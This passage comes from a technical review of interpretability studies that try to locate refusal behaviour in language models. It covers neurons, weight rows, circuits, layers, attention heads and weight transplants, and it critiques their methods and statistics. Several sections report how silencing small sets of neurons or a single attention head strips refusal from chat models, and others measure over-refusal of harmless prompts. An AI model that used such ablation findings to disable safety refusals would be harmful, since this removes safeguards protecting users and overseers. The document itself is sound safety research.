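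The group of 50 also seems to depend on how the researchers defined refusal and which prompts they used. When they measured the margin with an entirely different refusing word, only 30% of the neurons were the same. When they repeated the search with prompts about suicide, 66% were the same, but the most important neuron in the original group was not in the top 500. Silencing the original group also made the model refuse 7 of 17 suicide-related prompts that it had previously answered unclearly. If those 50 neurons controlled refusal in general, silencing them should not have produced new refusals.

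The effect also varies between models. Silencing 50 neurons cut the margin by 39% in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, but had no effect in Gemma 2 9B. In the Llama model, silencing 50 neurons flipped 5 of 12 refusals, and silencing 1,000 flipped all 12. But silencing 1,000 also damaged about half of the replies, one of which ran words together into nonsense. With that much damage, the loss of refusal is little evidence of where refusal is located.

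The same caution applies to the figures for contrastive neuron attribution, because they come from a keyword classifier. The judge's score rose only slightly for the Llama models, as one would expect if many of the silenced neurons controlled phrasing. It rose considerably more for the Qwen models, so their silenced neurons probably also affected some decisions to help.

The paper's baselines are also hard to reconcile. The unaltered Llama 3.2 1B model refuses 90% of the harmful prompts in one table and 43% in another. The paper attributes such differences to using fewer prompts to find the neurons in the second case, but that cannot change the refusal rate of an unaltered model. Refusals fell in all eight models in both sets of results, so the evidence that they fall is stronger than the evidence for how much.

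### An audit that installs refusal

A refusal rate can fall for several reasons, so it is hard to learn much from removing refusal. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make models refuse more. They were testing selectors, the methods other studies use to rank a model's parts by importance, to see whether the highly ranked parts cause the behaviour.

Eswar and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a row of a weight matrix, in either attention or an MLP. Their counts are therefore not comparable with counts of MLP neurons. Each row produces one output number, and setting the row to zero makes that number zero. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,376,256 such rows.

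They began with ordinary language. Seven selectors, one of them random, ranked the rows of five base models. The researchers zeroed a given share of the rows that each selector ranked lowest, and separately the same share of those it ranked highest. If the ranking is sound, a model should survive losing its least important rows and collapse without its most important ones. They measured the damage by perplexity (PPL), which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text, and scored each selector by the difference:

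$$\text{validity gap} = \text{PPL}_{\text{highest-ranked rows zeroed}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{lowest-ranked rows zeroed}}$$

The effect of removing rows depended heavily on how they were ranked. Removing the 30% of rows ranked lowest by integrated gradients left Llama 3.1 8B with a perplexity of 98, compared with 830 for layer-wise relevance propagation. Both are attribution methods, which trace a model's output back through the network to estimate what each part contributed. A combined ranking from the two did better than either, with a perplexity of 66. Ranking rows by average activation gave a perplexity of about 140,000, so the lowest-ranked rows included many the model needed.

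Yet the ranking by average activation was one of the most stable. Eswar and colleagues compared rankings based on 8 text samples with rankings based on 128, using a correlation that equals 1 when the order is identical. Average activation scored 0.994, while relevance propagation had the lowest score of the selectors compared, 0.913, but the largest validity gap. A selector can therefore produce a stable ranking that doesn't reflect what matters.

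This weakens one argument that small groups of neurons control refusal. Chen and colleagues cited agreement between their training runs as evidence for safety neurons, and Liu and colleagues found 50 neurons using each half of their prompts, 47 of which were the same. Such agreement shows that a method is repeatable, but only the effects of changing the neurons can show that it found the right ones.

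Eswar and colleagues tested refusal in four chat models, using matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on five subjects. They looked for rows that pushed a model towards a compliant opening more strongly on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and ranked rows lower if they mattered for ordinary language. Then they zeroed the highest-ranked rows. If the selector had found the right rows, the model should refuse more harmful prompts and still answer the harmless ones.

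On hate and crime prompts, the attribution methods raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. Selection by average activation instead cut refusals on hate prompts from 49% to 12%. That method ignores the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, so its failure isn't direct evidence against contrastive neuron attribution, which relies on that contrast.

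The researchers tested whether the attribution methods had identified specific rows that mattered or only the right layers, in which case any rows in those layers would have worked. For each subject, they built three random sets of rows in Llama 3.1 8B, each with the same number of rows in every layer as the set chosen by relevance propagation.

| Subject | Rows zeroed | Harmful prompts refused, chosen rows | Harmful prompts refused, random rows (average) |
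|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

Zeroing the chosen rows produced much more refusal than zeroing random ones on every subject, so the effect depends on which rows are zeroed as well as on their depth. This comparison slightly overstates the effect, because zeroing random rows can itself reduce refusal. On hate, the intact model refused 49% of prompts. Zeroing the chosen rows put refusal about 32 points above that rate and 54 points above the rate for the random sets.

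Eswar and colleagues call this control a test of specificity. Earlier, specificity meant having few side effects, and the edits did less well by that measure. On a harder set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 22 to 34 points after the edits for hate and crime, and to zero after the heaviest edits for medical and legal prompts.

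The measurement is also partly circular, because Eswar and colleagues used refusing openers to choose the rows, and the classifier that counted refusals is sensitive to the same kind of phrase. It might have counted a model as refusing when the model had learned only to begin like a refusal. They acknowledge this, and point out that the edits for hate and crime also produced refusal rates of 76% to 98% on a separate benchmark covering 45 categories of harm. That makes a purely superficial effect less likely, though they say a judge less dependent on phrasing would settle the question.

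The audit doesn't show that a few neurons control refusal. Zeroing 2% of the rows in Llama 3.1 8B means zeroing about 27,500 of them, and 10% is almost 138,000. These rows also don't contain refusal in any simple sense, since the researchers chose them for promoting compliance. In the earlier toy model, they would be neurons that subtract from the refusal score. Removing enough of them lets whatever already promotes refusal determine the response, but doesn't show which parts of the model promote it.

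### Many different sets will do

The two attribution methods both installed refusal, but they did so with largely different rows. Eswar and colleagues compared the top 1% of rows from each method using Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number of distinct items in both together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap was between 3% and 6% in every model and on every subject, which means two sets of equal size share roughly 6% to 11% of their members. Two random selections of 1% would have an overlap of about 0.5%, so the methods' overlap is far above chance, but most of what they select still differs.

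Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant because many sets of rows are sufficient to produce it. They don't claim that any one set is necessary or unique. They connect this with Wollschläger and colleagues' finding of several independent refusal directions, a link that is plausible but untested. There might be many ways to make a model refuse simply because thousands of rows each push it slightly towards compliance. An unedited model's refusals could still depend on one particular mechanism.

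*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of redundancy. The researchers searched three base models for refusal circuits, meaning small sets of MLP units (again, rows of weight matrices) that can produce refusals when the other MLP units are off. They kept the weights fixed and trained an on/off switch for each unit, rewarding settings where the model refused harmful requests with only the selected units on and complied with only the remaining units on.

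The resulting circuits made up less than 1% of the units. On harmful questions not used in the search, the intact base models refused 16–48% of the time. With only the circuit's MLP units on, the models refused every question, and with the circuit off they refused none. On a second benchmark, silencing the circuit raised the rate of harmful compliance from 33–48% to 88–91%. Silencing random sets of units of the same size had a much smaller effect.

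These results are weaker evidence that the circuit is necessary and sufficient for refusal than they appear, because the search made both tests easier to pass. Choosing a setting for each of the roughly one million switches in Llama 3 8B is a kind of training, and it could have assembled a route to refusal that the intact model never uses. The test of the isolated circuit also used only harmful questions, so a circuit that refused everything would also have scored 100%. In the necessity test, the search had favoured circuits whose removal made the rest of the model comply, while the random sets were not selected this way.

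When Yu and colleagues repeated the search from scratch on the same model, they found different circuits that also worked. The average overlap, measured as shared units divided by all units in either circuit, was 26%, so two circuits of equal size would share about 41% of their units. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model implements refusal redundantly.

Silencing one circuit reduced refusals to almost nothing, but if the model had several working refusal circuits, the others should still have produced refusals. The circuits may all depend on the units they share. Yu and colleagues suggest that these units may support basic language ability, in which case they would not be specific to refusal. Alternatively, a circuit found by the search may be able to produce refusals in isolation but play only a small part in the intact model. Silencing the shared and unshared units separately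 would help to decide between these explanations.

A search can also miss neurons that serve as backups for others. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, repeats its search to find these backups. A single search may therefore find too few neurons.

None of the groups of neurons has passed a demanding test of uniqueness. Contrastive neuron attribution has the weakest evidence, since its paper reports no comparison with random neurons. The other studies make that comparison, but it is easy to pass when most of a model's neurons have little to do with refusal. Wang and Veitch's harder test would apply the best possible edit to each rival group.

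Liu and colleagues report that silencing the 50 neurons they selected in Llama 3.1 8B cut the refusal margin by 30%, while silencing 50 neurons selected by a rival, gradient-based method cut it by 43%. Silencing either group would probably have cut the margin much more than silencing 50 random neurons, so a comparison with random neurons alone would not have shown that a better group existed.

There is more evidence for the narrow claim that, in several models, a group containing far less than 1% of the MLP neurons is necessary for many stock refusals. But in Qwen3 4B, where researchers checked most carefully whether the model actually complied, the model could still withhold help without those neurons.

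### Did the neurons exist before safety training?

If pretraining creates the neurons involved in refusal, safety training might only need to strengthen or redirect them. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* proposes a version of this idea. The same search on base models found neurons that distinguished harmful from benign prompts, mostly in the late layers, as in the chat models. Changing the strength of these neurons in a base model altered the content of its answers but reportedly did not make it refuse. The paper concludes that fine-tuning turns this existing distinction into a gate that controls refusal. *Model Neuroscience*, Nous Research's summary of its own work, similarly describes alignment training as connecting a structure already in the base model to a behavioural gate.

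According to the paper, fine-tuning largely replaces the individual neurons, so "structure" here should not be read as a fixed set of neurons. Of the 200 neurons that best separated harmful from benign prompts in the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, only 17 were also among the top 200 in its base model. In Qwen 2.5 3B, 28 were. Fewer than two would overlap by chance, so there is some continuity.

Only the refusal neurons' position in the late layers held up, and that isn't particular to refusal. In the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, 87% of the top refusal neurons were in the last three layers. The same search found 86.5% of the top neurons for questions about capital cities in those layers, and 82.5% of those for subject-verb agreement. The method may find large differences in the late layers whichever two sets of prompts it compares.

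The behavioural test on base models is also weaker than the one on chat models. Most of the base models refused very little to begin with, so there was little refusal to remove. In those that refused more, silencing the neurons did seem to reduce refusal, from 35% to 21% in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 12% to 3% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper treats these changes as negligible, but the drop in Qwen is hard to reconcile with its statement that base models showed no change in refusal. The claim that strengthening the neurons never produces refusal rests mainly on illustrative answers to a single question.

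*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) instead reports that refusal neurons emerge in pretraining, because they already respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts in base models. A gate could still be added later, since a neuron can respond to harmful prompts differently without causing a refusal. The two accounts define a refusal neuron differently. If a neuron only has to separate the prompts and later take part in refusal, refusal neurons exist before safety training. If it must already cause refusals, finding out whether they exist that early requires an experiment that changes a base model's behaviour.

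Yu and colleagues ran such an experiment, and the result favours an origin in pretraining. Silencing their circuits removed nearly all refusals from base models that had received no safety training. This need not conflict with the failure to find a working gate in base models, because the two searches used different criteria. Contrastive neuron attribution picks neurons that respond differently to two sets of prompts, and in a base model those differences may mostly reflect subject matter. Yu and colleagues' search picks units that help produce refusals, and it selects a larger share of the model's units.

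They also followed Llama 3 8B through the early stages of safety training, starting each search from the circuit found at the previous stage. The overlap between neighbouring stages fell gradually from 98% to 78%, and the base model's circuit overlapped by about 60% with those found after several stages. This suggests that training reworks an existing circuit, but the search method itself makes high overlap more likely. Two fresh searches at a single stage overlapped by only 26%, so the overlaps between stages don't reliably measure how much the model's own mechanism changed.

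Liu and colleagues compared the weights of the base and chat versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and found that every change above their detection threshold was in attention. None of the 50 neurons they had identified had a weight change above that threshold. The base model already slightly favoured openers that refuse, by a margin of about 4, and the chat version favoured them by about 16. Liu and colleagues infer that training altered attention so that it sends a stronger signal through existing neurons. The comparison doesn't rule out changes to the neurons themselves, because many small changes below the threshold could add up.

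Chen and colleagues' experiment fits this account. When they copied the safety neurons' activations from a safety-trained model into a base model, the base model's answers became much safer. Its later layers could evidently use those activations. But the activations came from the trained model, so the result cannot show that the base model would have produced them on its own.

Safety training makes a larger difference at the level of directions. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed a refusal direction in the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the two had very low cosine similarity. They then tested both directions in the chat model. Removing the chat model's direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. Adding the chat model's direction made the model refuse every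 harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. A direction for truthfulness was nearly the same in both versions and worked equally well in either.

In a version of the model with only supervised fine-tuning, adding the base model's direction caused it to refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing that direction did not reduce its refusals of harmful ones. So at this stage the direction could still trigger refusal, but refusal no longer depended on it.

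The refusal mechanism may have changed less than the low similarity between the base and chat models' directions suggests. Du and colleagues' base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so most of the activations used to compute its "refusal direction" came from requests it did not refuse. Its direction may therefore reflect the difference between harmful and harmless subjects more than the chat model's does. Averaging only over requests that both models refuse would give a fairer comparison.

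Du and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Kissane and colleagues that a chat model's refusal direction did work in its base model. Together with Chen and colleagues' result, this suggests that a base model can already refuse when given the right internal signal, and that safety training mainly makes harmful requests produce that signal more reliably. Such training could leave the neurons that produce "I'm sorry" almost unchanged while changing the weights that activate them.

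## Which weights and layers carry refusal?

Researchers have also looked for refusal in individual weights, attention heads and whole layers. Early studies at each of these scales reported a small region that mattered for safety, but their tests differed so much that the results are hard to combine. A 2026 transplant study tests more directly where refusal is stored, by copying weights from a model that refuses into one that does not.

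### Three early claims

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in two Llama 2 chat models that contribute to safety and little else. They gave each weight two importance scores, one based on refusals of harmful requests and one based on answers to ordinary instructions. Each score estimates how much worse the model would predict those responses if the weight were set to zero. The researchers then selected the weights that scored high for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

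Removing fewer than 3% of the weights in this way left the 7-billion-parameter model refusing almost none of 100 harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six language tasks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before. In a model of this size, 3% is about 200 million weights.

Wei and colleagues also greatly weakened refusal by removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, which they report as 2.5%. A weight matrix is a sum of simple matrices, each of which detects one pattern in the input and writes one vector to the output. The matrix's rank is the number of simple matrices needed, and removing a rank means removing one of them. This can change every weight in the matrix, so the result doesn't show that refusal depends on only 2.5% of the weights.

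The 3% figure covers only the refusal weights that ordinary language tasks can mostly do without. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest refusal scores, without sparing those needed for ordinary tasks, refusal disappeared but accuracy fell to about 0.35. So the weights most important for refusal are also important for general language ability. The researchers also counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, which would include some warnings and nonsense.

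*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, instead reports that a short run of layers near the middle of a model, called safety layers, is crucial for telling harmful requests from normal ones. The first of the method's two steps compares last-token activations within pairs of harmless questions and within mixed pairs of one harmless and one harmful question. In the early layers, the activations are about equally similar in both kinds of pair. They then become less similar in the mixed pairs, and the layers where the difference between the two kinds of pair grows are the first estimate of the safety layers.

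The second step multiplies all the weights in a range of layers by a constant and counts how often the model refuses 731 questions that look harmful but aren't, such as how to kill a Python process. The researchers set the exact limits of the range by adjusting it and watching the count. Baek's seminar slides on the paper list the resulting ranges as layers 6–12 in Llama 3 8B, 6–14 in Llama 2 7B, 6–11 in Gemma 2B and 11–15 in Phi-3 mini. Baek adds that these layers seem to emerge from safety training, judging by the same comparison in base models.

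Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated both steps. The first gave similar results with ten different sets of harmful questions. In the second, they could not reproduce the original refusal counts for Llama 2, and the upper limit of the range changed with the question set. In Llama 3, refusals peaked when the range ended at layer 13, 16 or 28, depending on the set. Li and colleagues had to build their own refusal counter because the original was not available. This may explain some of the mismatch with the earlier counts, but not why their own results varied between question sets.

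The first step shows only where harmful and harmless requests become distinguishable in the activations. The second step is the only one that changes weights, and it failed, so there is little evidence that refusal is stored in those layers. Other methods also point to different depths. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (2024) places the critical layers among the early ones. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) finds that in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 11 responds more to harmful intent and deception, while layer 15 responds more to a broader range of policy violations.

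Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) identified the smallest region, a single attention head, in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. They disabled attention heads one at a time and scored each by how much this shifted the model's predicted response to a harmful request. Disabling the highest-scoring head, which changed about 0.006% of the model's parameters, raised the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 64% in Llama 2 7B chat. In Vicuna 7B, the rate rose from 27% to 55%.

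However, Zhou and colleagues chose the head separately for each request, from the 1,024 in the Llama model, so these figures don't show that any one head controls refusal in general. A later version of the score, which ranks heads over a whole dataset, provides better evidence for that. Disabling the top-ranked head reportedly raised the rate of harmful answers to 72%.

The method of disabling a head also mattered. Making it attend equally to all earlier tokens had a larger effect than shrinking its output almost to zero. If refusal depended only on the head's normal output, removing that output should have had about as large an effect. A head that attends equally to all earlier tokens still adds a vector to the residual stream, but an abnormal one, which may itself disrupt refusal.

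Zhou and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same base model share some safety heads. This fits the evidence that safety training builds on parts already present in the base model.

### Transplanting refusal

Zong and colleagues ran their transplants on two pairs of models. The first pair is RealSafe-R1-7B, an aligned model that received safety training on about 15,000 examples, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both use a 28-layer Qwen architecture. The second pair is saferlhf_ultra_sft, an aligned, fine-tuned Llama, and the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B.

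The Llama pair may not be well matched. The aligned model was built from the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, but Zong and colleagues list the base version as its counterpart. If they used the base version, the copied weights would reflect general instruction training as well as safety training.

For each test, they copied a chosen set of weight matrices into the counterpart to make a hybrid model. They selected only harmful and harmless prompts that the aligned model refused and its counterpart answered, so the harmless prompts were all cases of over-refusal by the aligned model. The main experiments used up to 30 prompts per set, and a follow-up on the Qwen pair used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

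The table gives the follow-up results. The second column, calculated from the Qwen architecture's dimensions, is the share of each hybrid's attention and MLP weights that came from the aligned model.

| Weights copied from the aligned model | Share of attention and MLP weights | Harmful prompts refused (of 100) | Harmless prompts refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 18% | 8 | 0 |
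| Middle five layers | 18% | 8 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 18% | 8 | 0 |
| First half of the layers | 50% | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 50% | 44 | 7 |
| All attention weights | 13% | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 87% | 61 | 33 |
| MLP weights in layers 8–11 | 12% | 13 | 1 |

Copying all the MLP weights transferred 61 of the aligned model's 100 refusals of harmful prompts, while copying all the attention weights transferred 8. The MLP weights also made the hybrid refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts. The aligned model had wrongly refused all 100 of these, so the 33% is not an ordinary over-refusal rate.

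*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* suggests why the mistaken refusals were transferred too. In the models it covers, MLPs generally push towards refusal about as much on harmless prompts as on harmful ones, while several attention heads do so mainly on harmful ones. If RealSafe works the same way, copying only its MLP weights would transfer the push towards refusal without the attention weights that help limit it to harmful requests. Zong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

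Activation patching also suggests that MLPs contribute to refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* reports that replacing an MLP's output on a harmless prompt with its output on a harmful one generally strengthens the refusal signal, and that the reverse generally weakens it.

Liu and colleagues found that the larger weight changes in Qwen 2.5 7B were all in attention. This doesn't necessarily contradict the transplant results, because that model was trained differently from RealSafe and the comparison left out small changes.

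### Is refusal concentrated in the MLPs?

The MLP transplant transferred 7.6 times as many refusals as the attention transplant, but MLPs in the Qwen architecture also have about seven times as many weights as attention. Most of the MLP transplant's advantage could therefore come from its size.

Zong and colleagues also divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and copied one block at a time. Each Qwen block has about as many weights as all the model's attention layers combined. The seven blocks transferred between 4 and 13 refusals each. The average was about 8, the same as for the attention weights, so in this pair the MLP weights transferred about as many refusals per weight as the attention weights did.

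The Llama pair provides more evidence that MLP weights carry more of refusal than their number alone would explain. Its MLPs have about four times as many weights as its attention layers, but copying them transferred about eight times as many refusals (42 versus 5, across three sets of 30 harmful prompts). These counts are small, and refusals need not rise in proportion to the number of weights copied, so the ratios are only a rough guide.

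Depth also matters somewhat. In the Qwen pair, the two best blocks were layers 8–11, which transferred 13 refusals, and layers 20–23, which transferred 11. If the MLPs' 61 refusals were divided equally among the seven blocks, each would account for about 9.

Even a single block is a large part of the model. The best one contains about 815 million weights, roughly four times as many as the 3% that Wei and colleagues removed from Llama 2. Adding blocks one at a time, and choosing the most effective addition at each step, produced the following counts of harmful prompts refused:

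| Blocks copied | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (of 100) | 13 | 29 | 42 | 52 | 54 | 64 | 61 |

It took three blocks, or about 2.4 billion weights, to transfer more than half as many refusals as copying all the MLPs did. The number of refusals rose fairly steadily over the first four blocks. If refusal were stored in one small part of the MLPs, the number should have jumped when that part was copied and then levelled off.

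The half of the network that matters more also differs between the two pairs. In the Qwen follow-up, the second half transferred 44 refusals and the first half 24, even though the best single block is in the first half. In the Llama pair, the first half transferred 18, 2 and 10 refusals on the three sets of 30 prompts, while the second half transferred 0, 2 and 0.

### Blocks that work together

The MLP and attention hybrids together refused at most 69 different prompts, and fewer if any prompts were refused by both:

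$$|R_{\text{MLP}} \cup R_{\text{attention}}| \le 61 + 8 = 69$$

The aligned model therefore refused at least 31 prompts that neither hybrid refused. Dividing the model by depth gives almost the same result. The hybrids made from its two halves refused 24 and 44 prompts, leaving at least 32 that neither refused.

Some refusals probably need both attention and MLP weights. But both transplants also left out other weights, such as those that encode the input tokens. The models' outputs are also partly random, so the aligned model might not have refused all 100 prompts on a second run. A hybrid with both the attention and MLP weights would help separate these explanations, but Zong and colleagues do not report one.

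The evidence that the MLP blocks interact is clearer. In the Qwen pair, layers 8–11 alone transferred 13 refusals and layers 16–19 alone transferred at most 7, but together they transferred 29. The model therefore refused at least 9 prompts that it had not refused with either block alone.

The effect is stronger in the Llama pair. No single block transferred more than 2 refusals out of 30 on any set of prompts. On one set, the eight blocks transferred a total of 3 refusals when copied one at a time, but 21 when copied together. On another set, the counts were 1 and 17.

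The blocks behave like the two neurons in the earlier toy model when its threshold was high. The low counts for single blocks therefore show only that one block is rarely enough on its own, not that most blocks are irrelevant.

Zong and colleagues also argue that adding aligned blocks can reduce refusal. In the Qwen follow-up, refusals fell from 64 to 61 when they added the seventh block. With the smaller sets of prompts, refusals fell at some point in five of the six sequences, and the largest fall was from 24 to 19.

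This is less convincing than the evidence that blocks reinforce one another. At each step, the researchers kept the combination with the highest count, which favours combinations that did well by chance. A later count is therefore likely to be lower even if the added block does no harm.

The follow-up also can't show whether six blocks offer a better trade-off than seven, because Zong and colleagues chose the blocks in a different order for harmless prompts. The six-block model that refused 64 harmful prompts was therefore different from the one that refused 23 harmless prompts. The smaller experiments used the same hybrids for both kinds of prompt. On one set, six blocks produced 24 justified refusals and 9 over-refusals, compared with 19 and 11 for all seven.

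### How far to trust the small differences

Zong and colleagues tested three orders for adding the blocks in the Qwen pair on 30 harmless prompts from a separate benchmark. The three hybrids are identical once all seven blocks are in place, yet they refused 3, 3 and 6 prompts. This unintentional repeat test shows that noise alone can produce a difference of three refusals in 30.

The strongest evidence for a particular depth comes from Zong and colleagues, who ran six searches, one for each of two pairs of models on each of three prompt sets. Layers 8–11 came first in all six, but they led by a single refusal in four and tied on refusals in the other two, where the tie was broken by counting other safe answers. The three searches within a pair used the same models, so they are not fully independent. Layers 8–11 came first again in the 100-prompt follow-up, so refusal may well be modestly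 concentrated there in the Qwen pair, but the evidence for the Llama pair is much thinner.

Results for individual layers are even more erratic. In one test on the Qwen pair, copying layer 8 alone transferred 5 refusals out of 30, copying layers 8–11 transferred 3, and copying layers 8 and 10 transferred none. These differences could reflect complicated interactions between layers, but with so few refusals they could just as easily be chance.

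The evidence on over-refusal in the Llama pair is also limited, because few harmless prompts passed the selection. Copying all the MLP weights caused over-refusal on none of the five prompts from one benchmark and on 3 of the 18 from another.

Selecting prompts on which the two models disagree makes the transplant's effect easier to measure, because any refusal by the hybrid is a change from the counterpart's answer. It also excludes every harmful request that the counterpart already refuses. Those may include the most obvious cases, and different weights could be responsible for refusing them. The 61% figure is therefore the share of the difference between the two models that the MLP weights transferred on these prompts, not the share of the aligned model's refusal that they produce overall. Zong and colleagues acknowledge that the larger test does not show whether the pattern holds for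 unfiltered prompts.

### Swapping the output of attention heads

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) looked for individual attention heads that cause over-refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as translating a sentence about a dangerous chemical. For each refusal, they replaced one head's output at the final prompt token with its output from a run where the model answered.

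The three strongest heads, all in layers 29 and 30 near the end of the network, each changed the decision in only 3 of 49 over-refusals. By contrast, steering the whole residual stream at layer 30 cut the over-refusal rate from 55% to about 18%. The stream there evidently carries a signal that affects refusal, but no single head supplies much of it.

Maskey and colleagues also tested 10 harmful requests that the model refused. They report no changed decisions for "all 15 heads", but they describe replacing one head at a time, so they may never have replaced all 15 together. Ten cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If patching changed a quarter of such decisions, a sample of ten would still show no changes about 6% of the time.

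These results are evidence against a single head acting as a bottleneck, but weaker evidence against a small group of heads, because replacing heads one at a time would miss redundant ones. The toy model with the low threshold shows this problem. Maskey and colleagues conclude that refusal is spread across several layers and varies with the task, but they caution that their experiments do not identify the circuits responsible.

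Zhou and colleagues found much larger effects using a more disruptive test. They altered heads throughout the prompt and the reply, whereas Maskey and colleagues replaced a head's output at one token with a normal output from another prompt. Zhou and colleagues also used older models and studied harmful requests. In Maskey and colleagues' experiment, removing a general refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20% but over-refusals only from 55% to 25%, so over-refusal may depend on partly different activity.

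### Could there still be a separate refusal module?

A separate module could exist but be too complex for these transplants to isolate. Li and colleagues propose a useful test. If a model has a fixed safety region, researchers should find roughly the same region whichever harmful requests they use to look for it.

Li and colleagues applied several published search methods to ten sets of harmful requests. For each method, they measured the Jaccard overlap of the ten resulting regions of weights, counting a weight as shared only if it appeared in all ten. With Wei and colleagues' main scoring method, the overlap in Llama 2 7B chat was between 0.29 and 0.42, depending on how many weights they selected. It fell to between 0.17 and 0.24 after they removed weights that were also important for ordinary tasks. They conclude that current methods don't find a stable region that is independent of the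 dataset.

The overlap is still far above chance. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would almost certainly have no weight in common, so an overlap of 0.29 at that size suggests a substantial shared core. But the model also uses much of that core for ordinary tasks. When each set covered a single type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, the regions also tended to overlap less for less similar subjects. This fits the idea that many refusals use the same core weights, along with other weights that matter more for some subjects than others.

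*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compares the main patterns of weight change produced by safety training and by training on harmful examples. The overlap between these two sets of changes was never the strongest of those compared, in any layer of any model tested. This makes it less likely that safety is simply stored in one distinct component, because both kinds of training should then mostly change that component, one strengthening it and the other weakening it. Such a component could still exist if harmful training weakens refusal by a different route.

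The better-supported kind of localisation is uneven concentration, in which some weights and layers contribute more to refusal than others. In some models, a small fraction of the weights is necessary for most stock refusals. None of these studies has isolated a small part of an aligned model that produces most of its refusals when copied into the model's counterpart, let alone one that does so without also causing over-refusal.

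## Why do one to ten examples in a prompt often fail to change refusal?

Further training can change how readily a model refuses, but a few examples in the prompt often seem to have no effect. One proposed explanation is that refusal is fixed in particular weights, which a prompt cannot alter. If that were right, anyone could gather evidence of localisation without looking inside the model, by showing that a few examples fail to change refusal.

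A paragraph in the limitations section of *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026), a paper mainly about how fine-tuning can weaken refusal, reports that prompts with 1 to 10 examples caused no loss of safety. It doesn't name the models, describe the examples or give scores, so readers can't tell how small an effect the test would have detected. To explain the result, it suggests that refusal "may be hard-coded in specific parameters or neurons", citing earlier work on safety neurons but not testing the idea.

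The paper also reports that fine-tuning on 100 to 200 examples had a negligible effect, so ten examples in a prompt may have failed because there were too few. Their content may also matter. The paper's approach uses no harmful material, so the examples were probably harmless requests with helpful answers, which would teach little to a model that already answers such requests.

### Where refusal stays steady

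*SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 24,860 multiple-choice questions about the law, with up to five worked examples in the prompt. For most models, the number of refusals stayed about the same as the number of examples rose.

Several models were exceptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused far fewer questions with two examples than with one, but its accuracy hardly improved, so many of the new answers must have been wrong. Vicuna 7B refused more often with examples than without, and Vicuna 13B's refusal rate fluctuated with the number of examples. A single example improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy more than any other model's, possibly because it refused less.

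The models refused few questions in this test, so refusals could not fall much. Even Vicuna 7B, which refused the most in the main results, refused only 721, or about 3%. Most of the questions were harmless, such as what to do about a bill for something you never ordered. The examples showed the models how to answer a legal question and were not chosen to change refusal. When Cao and colleagues instead altered the end of the prompt, none of the models refused. The weights were the same in both cases, so refusal on these questions depended on the prompt.

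Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a different kind of stability in Qwen3 8B while training it to predict how its own answers would change if part of the prompt were removed. For refusal, that part was a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that described the user. One system prompt described someone who worked for a children's homework programme, to encourage refusal, and another described a sex education teacher, to encourage an answer. The requests included harmful ones and harmless ones that look harmful.

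Changing the system prompt hardly ever turned a response into a refusal, and the trained model never learned to predict that outcome. Guo and colleagues attribute this to alignment training, but comparing the chat model with its base model would make that explanation easier to judge. The system prompts also gave Qwen little reason to refuse, because they described the user and didn't tell the model to do anything differently.

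### Prompts that increase refusal

A direct instruction has a much larger effect. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to the system prompt of three Qwen3 models, telling them they could not answer questions that violate regulations. The table shows averages over five sets of harmful prompts and five sets of harmless ones.

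| Model | Safe responses to harmful prompts, without the sentence | With the sentence | Harmless prompts refused, without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 65.7% | 77.9% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
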